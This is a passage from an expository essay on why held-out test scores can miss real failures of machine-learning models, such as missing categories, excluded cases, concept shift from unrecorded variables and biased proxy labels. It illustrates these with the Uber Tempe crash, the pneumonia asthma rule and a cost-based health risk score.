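A high error rate in one group can have several causes. In *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations*, Raynal, Slangen and colleagues (2026) imagine a classifier that is 95% accurate overall but keeps failing on one small group. The group's labels might be unreliable, its members might differ from the training cases, the record might lack a property that matters, or the model might ignore a difference that the record contains. To choose between these explanations, they propose getting independently verified labels for the group and measuring the property that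 might be missing. They have not tried the procedure on real data, but the advice is sensible because both steps add information that the original dataset lacked.

### A case with no category

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself when it hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, used the car's data to reconstruct what its software had computed.

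The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and a typical goal for its class. The goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, was usually to continue along that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no set goal either. The software could predict that she would cross the road only from her observed movement, and only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

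It never did so. The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away, and followed her until the end. Over that time the software changed its classification repeatedly:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
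| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between staying still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the class changed, the software stopped using the woman's earlier positions to predict her path and treated her as an object that had just appeared. The sensors had measured those positions, which would have shown that she was walking steadily across the road. When a class lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software combined that history with the goal of a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the next lane.

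The software placed her in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact, when avoiding her would have required harder braking than its design allowed. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking, to prevent sudden stops for false alarms. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

The software's categories were only part of the cause. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least slow down. It also blamed Uber's weak safety practices. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement.

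Uber's staff knew that people cross roads between crosswalks, but the company's software had no goal that represented this behavior. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators reported occasionally meeting such pedestrians, and operator training covered the situation.

The NTSB report doesn't describe a held-out test of the classifier, but such a test could easily have missed the fault. Labellers with a fixed list of classes must put a woman pushing a bicycle into one of them. If they chose "bicycle", the test would have counted the software's classification at 2.5 seconds as correct, although it led to a prediction that she would ride along the lane. A test that scores each moment separately also doesn't penalize what happens when the class changes. To expose the problem, a tester would have had to score the predicted paths on recordings that included people crossing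 between crosswalks.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes and to treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal. In the company's simulation of the same events, the new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. The simulation is good evidence that the engineers had fixed this fault, but they already knew which case to prepare for, so it gives little idea of how many other situations the software could not describe.

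Medicine has a similar problem. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that a new disease, or the marks a new treatment leaves on an image, can make a set of categories obsolete at any time. Until someone adds a category, a labeller must choose the nearest old one or leave the case out.

### Cases left out of the dataset

If a case never enters the dataset, it can't raise the measured error rate. Let e be the share of real cases that are missing, R the error rate on cases like those in the dataset, and R′ the error rate on the missing ones. The error rate over all cases is

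(1 − e)R + eR′.

A held-out test estimates R but not R′, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If R is 6% and a tenth of all cases are missing, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 5.4% to 15.4%. A larger test set would make the estimate of R more precise but leave that range almost unchanged.

The gap can be wide. The four-site study of Epic's sepsis model left out 30.1% of Michigan's encounters with sepsis. Suppose a hospital there uses a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining sepsis encounters. If it applied the same threshold to every encounter, it could catch from 42% to 72% of those with sepsis, depending on how many of the excluded ones the model catches.

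There are often good reasons to leave cases out. As a sensible precaution, Uber did not allow its cars to drive themselves in heavy rain or snow, on highways, or on roads it had not mapped, and it wrote these limits down. But a held-out test made from those drives would contain no heavy snow, however many miles it covered, so a good score would not justify relaxing the rule.

Curating a dataset can remove information that testers later need. *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images* reports that a model for rare neurological diseases made no errors on its internal test set. The researchers were suspicious of this result. The image collection no longer included patient identifiers, so nobody could check whether scans of the same person were in both the training and test data. The researchers could remove exact copies of a file, but not neighbouring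 slices from one scan.

We can't calculate even the range of possible error rates without knowing e, the share of cases left out of the dataset. We can't work out e from the dataset itself, because it lists only the cases that were included. A hospital might be able to work it out from its full register of admissions, provided that the missing patients were admitted.

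## How an unrecorded variable becomes distribution shift

Even if a dataset leaves nobody out, a model trained on it can fail if the mix of patients later changes. Suppose p(y|w), the chance that a real case w has the label y, never changes. The model can learn only p(y|x), the chance of y among all the cases that share the record x, and that can still change when the mix of those cases changes.

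For a given x, take all the real cases with φ(w) = x. The chance of y among them is an average of p(y|w), weighted by how common each case is:

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|w) p(w) / Σ p(w),

where both sums cover the cases with φ(w) = x. The weights p(w) depend on the population. If one kind of case becomes more common, p(y|x) moves towards the value of p(y|w) for that kind. A change in which real cases occur has then become concept shift in the records, although the disease behaves as it always did. No individual patient or chart has to be unusual for this to happen.

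The average p(y|x) stays the same for every possible mix of cases if and only if all cases with the record x have the same p(y|w), which means φ loses nothing that bears on the outcome. In *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) give the same formula for the later step where a model turns a record into an internal state. They write that the average stays fixed in general only if this step is invertible, meaning that no two records produce the same internal state. That condition is stricter than necessary. For example, a chart that omits patients' taste in music gives many different people the same record, but this does no harm if taste in music is unrelated to their risk.

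Sometimes p(y|w) itself seems to change. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives revised treatment protocols as an example of concept shift. If we count the treatment a patient will receive as part of w, the protocol is one more unrecorded variable, one that changes for everyone at once.

### Two types of patient with one record

Suppose two types of patient, a and b, have identical charts. Of type a, 90% have a certain condition, and of type b, 10%. At the hospital that supplies the training data, 80% of these patients are type a, so

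p(y=1|x) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

The best single answer is 1, which is wrong for 10% of type a patients and 90% of type b patients, or 26% overall. A large held-out test on such charts would show an error rate of about 26%.

A second hospital starts using the model. Only 20% of these patients there are type a, so p(y=1|x) is 0.26. The model still predicts 1 and is wrong for 74% of them. The charts look the same as before because p(x) has not changed.

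If the second hospital retrains the model on its own labelled charts, the answer becomes 0 and the error returns to 26%. Most of the errors are then for type a patients, 90% of whom get the wrong answer. If the hospitals record the type instead, a model can answer 1 for type a and 0 for type b. Its error is then 10% at both hospitals, because the new field has lowered the error floor.

The first hospital could not have detected this danger from its own data. Its charts, labels and held-out score would be the same if every patient had a 74% risk, and then no change in the mix would matter. With two types, a model that always answers 1 has an error of 0.9 − 0.8s, where s is the share of type a, so its error ranges from 10% to 90% depending on the mix.

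The standard remedy for covariate shift, as Johansson and colleagues describe it, is to weight each training record by its frequency in the new population divided by its frequency in the old one. In this example that ratio is 1, so weighting doesn't help either. An alarm for unusual records wouldn't go off. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers changed the labels but not the records. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points on nine of ten datasets, while detection stayed close to its no-shift baseline.

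### A variable the model ignores

A model can also discard a variable that is in the record. Johansson and colleagues illustrate a possible consequence with an example in which each record consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, both between −1 and 1. The label is 1 if x₂ is positive and 0 otherwise. The two numbers have opposite signs in every training case and the same sign in every new case.

Two models each use one of the numbers. The first answers 1 when x₁ is negative, and the second answers 1 when x₂ is positive.

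| Quadrant | Data | Correct label | Model using x₁ | Model using x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | Training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lower right | Training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper right | New | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lower left | New | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both models make no errors on the training data. On the new data, the model using x₂ is always right and the model using x₁ is always wrong. (The paper prints one rule, "1 if positive", for both models, but the model using x₁ needs the opposite rule to fit the training data.)

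The example is aimed at a family of methods for adapting a model to a new setting with no labelled cases. These methods train a network to make few errors on the old data while producing internal states with a similar distribution on old and new data. Both models meet both requirements perfectly, since x₁ and x₂ are each spread evenly from −1 to 1 in both datasets. Labelled old data and unlabelled new data are therefore not enough to identify the right model. Johansson and colleagues conclude that adaptation often depends entirely on assumptions about things nobody can observe.

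In this case, a developer who compared the full records would at least notice that the new ones lie in a region with no training data. If the dataset had contained only x₁, the developer would not have had that warning, because old and new records would look alike even though the relation between x₁ and the label had reversed.

### When using a model changes the mix

So far the mix has changed for reasons unrelated to the model, but a hospital can also change it by acting on a model's predictions. In the mid-1990s, a US project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the project's programs learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying.

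Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. Caruana and colleagues say their risk would have been much higher without hospital care. The evidence for this explanation is doctors' judgement. According to a later talk about the project, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors said it was "probably" what had happened, and added that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help earlier.

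Caruana and colleagues analysed one of the project's datasets, which has 14,199 patients and 46 recorded features, including age, asthma, blood tests and x-ray findings. None of the features records intensive care. Call that unrecorded variable u. The risk for a patient with asthma is then

p(death | asthma) = Σ p(death | asthma, u) p(u | asthma),

where the sum covers patients with and without intensive care. To take invented numbers, suppose 5% of patients with asthma die if they get intensive care and 25% die if they don't. If 90% get it, the death rate is 7%, which is below the 10.9% for all patients in the dataset. A hospital that sends these patients home because of the 7% might reduce the share in intensive care to 10%, and the death rate would rise to 23%.

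The asthma rule would have passed a held-out test, since doctors had treated the test patients the same way as the training patients. Adding a field for intensive care would not fix the problem as easily as recording the type did in the earlier example, because the care comes after the decision that the model is meant to inform. The field would still be blank when the doctor needed a prediction. The doctor wants to know how the patient would fare at home, and the data probably contain few asthma patients who went home.

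The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a weight. The project still chose logistic regression for use with patients. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but its developers could find the weight for asthma and change it. They feared that the networks had learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women also received more aggressive care, for example, a network might have recommended sending them home.

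Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible model whose predictions are a sum of separate curves, most of them for a single feature, so that a doctor can inspect each one. Its AUROC on 4,352 held-out patients was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.843 for logistic regression. The model learned the asthma pattern again. It also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the researchers suspect has a similar cause. Doctors could spot the problem by reading the model only because they already knew that asthma is dangerous. They would probably have accepted an equally misleading pattern that sounded plausible.

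### How often concept shift explains a loss

To find out how much these changes matter in practice, researchers have to separate concept shift from covariate shift in real data. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, give a method. Let P be the training population and Q the new one. Write E(A, B) for the model's error when the records come from A and the labels for those records come from B. The method constructs a third distribution of records, S, made up of records that are reasonably common in both populations. The increase in error is then

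E(Q, Q) − E(P, P) = [E(S, P) − E(P, P)] + [E(S, Q) − E(S, P)] + [E(Q, Q) − E(S, Q)].

In the middle bracket the records stay the same and only the labels change, so it measures concept shift. The other two brackets measure covariate shift. In the two-hospital example, the middle bracket would account for the whole 48-point increase.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this method to data from the US census and from traffic records. They trained models in one place or period, tested them in another, and found 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. Their introduction attributes 80% of these pairs mainly to concept shift. Their results section gives 87%, counting every pair in which concept shift accounted for more than half of the drop. These are some of the cases they describe in detail:

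| Prediction | Trained on → tested on | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of at least $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Taxi ride of at least 30 minutes | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Severe traffic accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income of at least $50,000 | Mostly younger → mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

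Liu and colleagues created the last case artificially by changing the proportions of age groups within California. It shows that covariate shift alone can substantially reduce a model's performance.

The 80% figure applies to large drops in census and traffic data and doesn't show how common concept shift is elsewhere. The figure also depends on how the method treats records that occur in only one of the two places. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, note that concept shift has no definite value for such records, because there is nothing to compare them with. The method of Cai and colleagues compares labels only where records overlap, so if a model fails on records that exist only in the new place, the method counts the failure as covariate shift, whatever its cause.

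Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables are the main reason for concept shift in their data, and they tested this in one case. The income model trained on California data did worst in Puerto Rico on graduates in fields such as management, finance and education. These jobs depend on communication, and most Puerto Ricans speak mainly Spanish. The dataset had no field for English proficiency, but the census survey behind it did. When they added the field, the drop in accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1.

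Their result fits the example with two types of patient well. Some Californians also speak little English, so a model could presumably learn from them how speaking little English relates to income, once the data identified them. But Liu and colleagues chose the variable after finding where the model failed, and they describe the case study as an illustration rather than a rigorous analysis. Adding the same variable made no significant difference when they tested the Californian models in South Dakota. Namkoong, in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, a talk on this research, gives a similar example from employment data, in which a model trained in West Virginia without information on education did worse in Maryland.

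### Why looking for stable relationships disappoints

Invariance methods are a popular response to distribution shift. They search training data from several places or periods, called environments, for relationships that hold in all of them. The best known, invariant risk minimization (IRM), looks for features that give the same best classifier in every environment. A related idea is to use only features that cause the outcome, since causes should work the same way everywhere.

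Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this idea on 16 prediction tasks about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they selected the features that almost certainly affect the outcome, and made a wider selection that also included features with a plausible but uncertain effect. For diabetes, the strict selection had four of the 25 features, including education and past smoking. The wider one added obesity and diet, which may affect diabetes but may also change after a diagnosis. They left high blood pressure out of both because they considered it a consequence of diabetes.

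In all 16 tasks, models with every available feature were the most accurate, within the margin of error, both in the training environments and in new ones. The wider selection also did at least as well as the strict one. Nastl and Hardt identified consequences of the outcome in five tasks, and adding these to the causes improved accuracy in new environments every time.

Part of the explanation is that the strict selections contained little information. In one task they included five of 7,491 features, and in seven of the 16 tasks the models that used them did little more than give the most common answer. Strict-selection models lost less accuracy on out-of-distribution data in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, where the model was again giving the most common answer.

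Nastl and Hardt also tried IRM and four related methods on the eight tasks that had enough environments. None did better than ordinary training on the wider selection of causes.

Nastl and Hardt don't think this contradicts the theory. The theory guarantees that a model based on causes has the smallest possible worst-case error, but it assumes that the dataset contains every direct cause of the outcome. It also allows the features to change by any amount. When real changes are milder, a model that also uses other features can do much better than the worst case. In their simulations, the causal features performed better only after a strong shift.

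Unrecorded variables can violate the assumption about direct causes. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) explains that if some causes are missing from the data, a change in them can change the relation between the recorded causes and the outcome, even though the causal mechanism stays the same. Suppose a developer has training data from two hospitals, where type a makes up 80% and 60% of the patients. The chance of the condition given the chart is 74% at the first and 58% at the second. "Always answer 1" is the best rule at both, so it looks stable, but it is wrong for 74% of patients at a third hospital where only 20% are type a. If the developer also requires the probabilities to agree across the training hospitals, no rule based on the chart will pass.

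*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) explains Nastl and Hardt's findings using an unrecorded variable u whose distribution differs between environments. If u affects only the recorded features, which in turn affect the outcome, the result is covariate shift: p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. If u affects only the outcome, which in turn affects the features, p(y) changes but p(x|y) does not. An invariance method can exploit either pattern. If u affects both the features and the outcome, which Reddy and colleagues consider the usual case, all of these distributions can change at once. The relation that stays the same involves u, so it is missing from the data.

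In one simulation, the outcome rises with x in every environment, but a line fitted to the combined data slopes downwards. IRM and two similar methods made much the same mistake. A model that also received summary figures for x in each environment, such as its average, found the upward slope. A model with an extra variable related to u did better still.

Reddy and colleagues also offer a theorem that a model should learn separate relationships for separate environments when u affects both the features and the outcome. Its proof relies on an inequality that fails when, for example, the outcome is nearly a copy of a recorded feature, so the simulations are better evidence than the theorem. Their measurements of concept shift in real datasets don't support the claim either, because most exceed 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no outcome.

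### When another variable helps

Reddy and colleagues also tested five training methods on benchmark tasks with the same three sets of features. For boosted decision trees, average accuracy in new environments was 69.9% with the strict selection of causes, 76.7% with the wider selection and 77.0% with all the features. For an ordinary neural network, the averages were 69.7%, 73.8% and 73.3%. IRM reached its highest average, 64.9%, with all the features. Most of the gain came from the first added group of variables, and the rest made little difference or slightly reduced accuracy. These averages come from randomly chosen settings, so careful tuning might narrow the gaps between methods.

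A variable that doesn't cause the outcome can still be useful as a proxy, carrying information about something the record lacks. Suppose the chart of every type a or type b patient contained a test result that indicates the right type 90% of the time. A model that answers 1 when the test indicates a, and 0 when it indicates b, is wrong for 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of each type, so its error is 18% at both hospitals, whatever the mix. Some concept shift remains, because the chance of the condition after an "a" result is 88% at the first hospital and 65% at the second. The yes-or-no answers are still the best available, but a doctor who relied on the first hospital's percentages at the second would be misled.

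This works only if the proxy keeps its relation to the missing variable. In Johansson's example, x₁ was a perfect proxy for x₂ in the training data, and then the relation reversed. In the pneumonia data, asthma was partly a proxy for intensive care, and acting on the model would have broken the connection. Nastl and Hardt name predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital as a task where causal methods might do better. Their results suggest that such reversals were uncommon, or too weak to matter much, in the 16 tasks they studied.

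One simple explanation they offer for their results is that if each environment is a reweighted version of the others, the best model in one is the best in all. This is true if the weights depend only on the record. In the two-hospital example, the second hospital is also a reweighted version of the first, but it has more healthy patients and fewer sick ones with the same chart, so the best answer changes from 1 to 0.

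The record of which tests hospital staff ordered, and when, is a useful proxy, but many developers discard it because testing habits vary between hospitals. In the pneumonia data, patients with no result for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, had a lower predicted risk, probably because doctors seldom order the test for people who look healthy. In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) trained models on intensive-care patients admitted on weekdays and tested them on patients admitted at weekends. Models that ignored the pattern of testing were less accurate and transferred less well to weekend patients. The change from weekdays to weekends in the same hospital is fairly mild, though, and the proxy would be useless in a hospital that ordered every test for every patient.

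Reddy and colleagues conclude that no finite set of added variables can fully remove the ambiguity that unrecorded ones create. This is too strong as a general claim, since adding one variable removes the ambiguity in the example with two types. But a hospital could not tell from its charts alone that it had recorded every variable that matters.

Labelled cases from the new setting provide the missing information more directly. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, studied 7,650 pairs of training and test locations in US census data. They used a language model to turn each person's record into a list of numbers, trained a small network on those numbers, and adjusted it with 32 labelled cases from the new location. For predicting public health insurance, the adjustment improved performance by an average of 1.2 percentage points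 across 2,550 pairs, and by 5.4 points in the 500 hardest.

### Labels made from the image itself

Liu and colleagues expect concept shift to be rarer in image recognition, because people usually label an image by looking at it. If two scenes produce the same image, a labeller has no basis for giving them different labels. All the cases with the record x then have the same p(y|w), so p(y|x) stays fixed whatever the mix of those cases. p(y|x) can still change if labellers are careless or follow different conventions, but not because of something outside the image. This may be why models that do better on familiar images also tend to do better on new ones. Liu and colleagues found this pattern to be much weaker where concept shift dominates.

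The protection disappears if the label comes from something other than the model's input. CIFAR-10's labels in effect came from the full-size pictures, so two different objects could in principle have the same small image but different labels. A hospital that labels x-rays with later biopsy results has the same problem as one that predicts deaths from charts.

Even when people label the image itself, only the relationship between the image and the recorded label is protected from shift. If a disease becomes more common among patients whose x-rays a radiologist labels as healthy, p(y|x) stays the same and p(y*|x) rises. The model's score would not change, even though the model and the radiologist would both miss more sick patients.

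## How flawed labels and instruments produce bias that testing misses

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 300 with the same disease. Doctors diagnose all 300 in the first group but only 200 in the second, perhaps because people in the second group find it harder to get an appointment. A developer trains a model on the diagnoses, and it learns to reproduce them perfectly. A held-out test that treats the diagnoses as correct finds no errors for either group, but the model misses 100 sick people, all of them in the second group.

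Suppose another model finds all 300 sick people in each group. When the developer compares its results with the recorded diagnoses, the model appears to raise 100 false alarms, so the developer picks the worse model. More test data from the same doctors would contain the same error.

### Fairness scored against the label

Researchers who study algorithmic fairness usually compare a model's results across groups. Let A be a person's group and ŷ the model's prediction. Two of the best-known measures are:

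- Equal error rates, also called equalised odds: P(ŷ = 1 | y, A) is the same for every group. Among people whose label is 1, the model misses the same share in each group, and among people whose label is 0, it raises false alarms for the same share.
- Calibration within groups: P(y = 1 | ŷ, A) is the same for every group. People who get the same prediction have the same chance of the label, whichever group they belong to.

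Equal error rates and calibration came into conflict over COMPAS, a score meant to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend after release. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) recount the dispute in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*. The news organisation ProPublica showed that COMPAS's error rates differed between racial groups and accused its maker, Northpointe, of racial discrimination. Northpointe replied that the score was calibrated. Researchers then proved that no model can satisfy both measures except in special cases, such as when it makes no errors or when the label is equally common in every group.

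The first model in the disease example is one of these special cases. It satisfies both measures because it makes no errors against the labels, yet it misses a third of the sick people in the second group. The better model fails both measures. Its apparent false-alarm rate, for example, is 12.5% in the second group (100 of the 800 people without a diagnosis) and zero in the first. As Loftus and colleagues point out, a model can satisfy either measure and still preserve a bias that is already in y.

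The inequality that relates a model's error on the label to its error on the outcome of interest, y*, also applies to each group separately. Suppose a model disagrees with 5% of the labels in both groups, but 2% of the labels are wrong in the first group and 20% in the second. Its error rate on y* is then between 3% and 7% in the first group and between 15% and 25% in the second. Testing against the labels would therefore find no gap between the groups, even though their error rates on y* differ by at least 8 percentage points.

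Testing can also show a performance gap between groups where none exists. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* distinguishes label bias, which is systematic, from random label errors. If random errors are more common in one group's labels, the model's measured error rises for that group even if its predictions are just as good. Standard collections of chest x-rays seem to have the most label errors for the oldest patients, so a lower score for those patients is weak evidence that a model is less accurate for them.

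### Qualities and their stand-ins

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities a decision should depend on (the construct space) from the things people can record (the observed space). *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) gives examples of both. A college might care about intelligence and success in its courses but record IQ and grades. A bank cares about frugality and creditworthiness but records a customer's debts and whether she defaults on a loan.

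Friedler and colleagues show that proving a decision process is fair requires an assumption about how people's records relate to their actual qualities, and that different approaches to fairness need different assumptions. Someone who wants to treat people with similar records alike has to assume that similar records mean similar qualities. Someone who wants equal results for two groups may be assuming that the groups have similar qualities and that any difference in their records comes from how the data were recorded. The same dataset can fit either person's assumptions.

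In this account the construct space is unknowable, which seems too pessimistic. Nobody can measure health or creditworthiness perfectly, but a second measurement with different faults can provide evidence about the first. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, offer a more practical approach, which borrows the idea of construct validity from the social sciences and divides it into seven parts. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) uses their scheme to examine a measure of bias in search rankings, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. Between them they explain the parts roughly as follows:

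- Face validity: does the measure look plausible?
- Content validity: does it cover every relevant aspect of the concept?
- Convergent validity: does it agree with other measures of the same concept?
- Discriminant validity: what else does it capture?
- Predictive validity: does it predict other things that the concept should be related to?
- Hypothesis validity: does it support what people already know about the concept?
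- Consequential validity: what happens when people use it?

A held-out test can't show whether its labels are valid, because it takes them as given. Consistent labels can still be wrong. Random errors make repeated measurements disagree, but a systematic error can recur every time. For example, a language model that grades answers might give each answer the same grade every time and still favour long answers over correct ones. A second model trained on those grades would learn to write long answers, and its test score from the same grader would go up.

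### Health cost in place of health need

American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are limited, so hospitals and insurers use commercial software to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used.

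The model uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict the cost of their medical care the following year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for its programme if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

The model looked fair when checked against its label, cost. At the median score, Black patients' later costs averaged $5,147 and White patients' averaged $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. The model was therefore well calibrated for both groups, and an auditor with only the insurance claims would probably have approved it.

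Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they also had hospital records of diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

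The bias arises because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but poverty, distance from a clinic, discrimination and distrust of doctors can still reduce the care a person gets. A sicker patient who gets less care can cost the same as a healthier one who gets more, and a model that predicts cost gives them the same score. In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, cost has good convergent validity because sick people usually cost more, but it fails on discriminant validity because it also captures access to care.

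The team estimated the effect on enrolment with a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The team then trained three new models on the same inputs with the same method, changing only the label. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of held-out patients with the highest scores from each model:

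| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label and reasonably well on the others, so a developer could have defended any of the three. But the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last.

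After the team contacted the manufacturer, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The national data are good evidence that the bias was not peculiar to one hospital. But the 84% reduction comes from an experiment with the model and does not show that patients became healthier.

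Human review did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random from patients with the same scores. That difference could easily be due to chance.

The number of chronic conditions is also a recorded label, and it has a similar fault. Patients usually have to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, and the Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits (4.31 a year, against 4.94). Some of their illnesses may be undiagnosed, which would make the real gap in health wider than the measured one. The finding is convincing because blood pressure, blood sugar and several other measurements all show a gap in the same direction. These measurements have different weaknesses, so a shared error is unlikely to explain them all.

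Comparing several outcome measures is thus a good way to find a biased label, and more recent work tries to do this with less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, published in 2025, introduces a method called AEquity, which compares how learnable each candidate label is for different groups. The paper reports that AEquity could identify the least biased of the same three labels from a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. However, AEquity can only compare labels that somebody recorded, so it could not have identified a better label if the hospital had kept only costs.

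A developer who did not build the dataset may not know that a label is a proxy. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a consensus statement, recommends that dataset builders state who chose the labels, how they produced them and which ones are proxies, and it gives health cost as an example of a proxy.

### When extra information makes decisions worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding features can make a model worse when the label is a biased proxy. Developers usually give a model every feature they have because they expect it to ignore the useless ones.

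Their main example is a judge who wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime. The data record only arrests, which depend on both a person's behaviour and how heavily the police patrol the neighbourhood. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but the first lives in a heavily policed area and the second in a lightly policed one. The first has probably committed fewer crimes, since each crime there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If behaviour otherwise differs little between the areas, she is also less likely than the second to commit another. But she may well be more likely to be arrested again, in which case a model that uses neighbourhood as an input will give her the higher risk score.

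The mathematics is short. Let x be the basic features, z the extra one, and g = E[y | x, z] the best prediction of the recorded label from both. Compared with the best prediction from x alone, using z changes the mean squared error on the outcome of interest by

E[Var(g | x)] − 2·E[Cov(g, y* | x)].

The first term measures how much z spreads out the predictions for people with the same x, and it can't be negative. The second term depends on whether those differences in prediction follow the real outcome. If z moves predictions in the wrong direction, the covariance is negative and the error must rise. The error also rises if z moves them in the right direction but so far that the covariance is less than half of the first term.

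If we replace y* with y, the covariance equals the first term and the whole expression becomes −E[Var(g | x)]. So the extra feature never hurts the best possible model when it is scored against the recorded label. Including the neighbourhood will improve the score on a held-out test even when it makes the judge's decisions worse.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried this on 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county. Nobody knows which of those people actually committed later crimes, so the researchers simulated the crimes under a range of assumptions, and they could not tell from the data which assumption was right. Leaving the neighbourhood out of the model improved its performance when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age and arrest record. It made performance worse when they assumed a strong enough link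 in the opposite direction.

Health data allow a firmer test because they include a measure of need as well as cost. The team used a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, and trained two models to predict cost. One used all 150 features, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs, age, sex and race. For every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the next year, and more Black patients.

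This result and Nastl and Hardt's finding that models with all the features were the most accurate in new places can both be true, because Nastl and Hardt scored their models against recorded labels. A developer who cares about something the label doesn't capture should be cautious about relying on Nastl and Hardt's finding.

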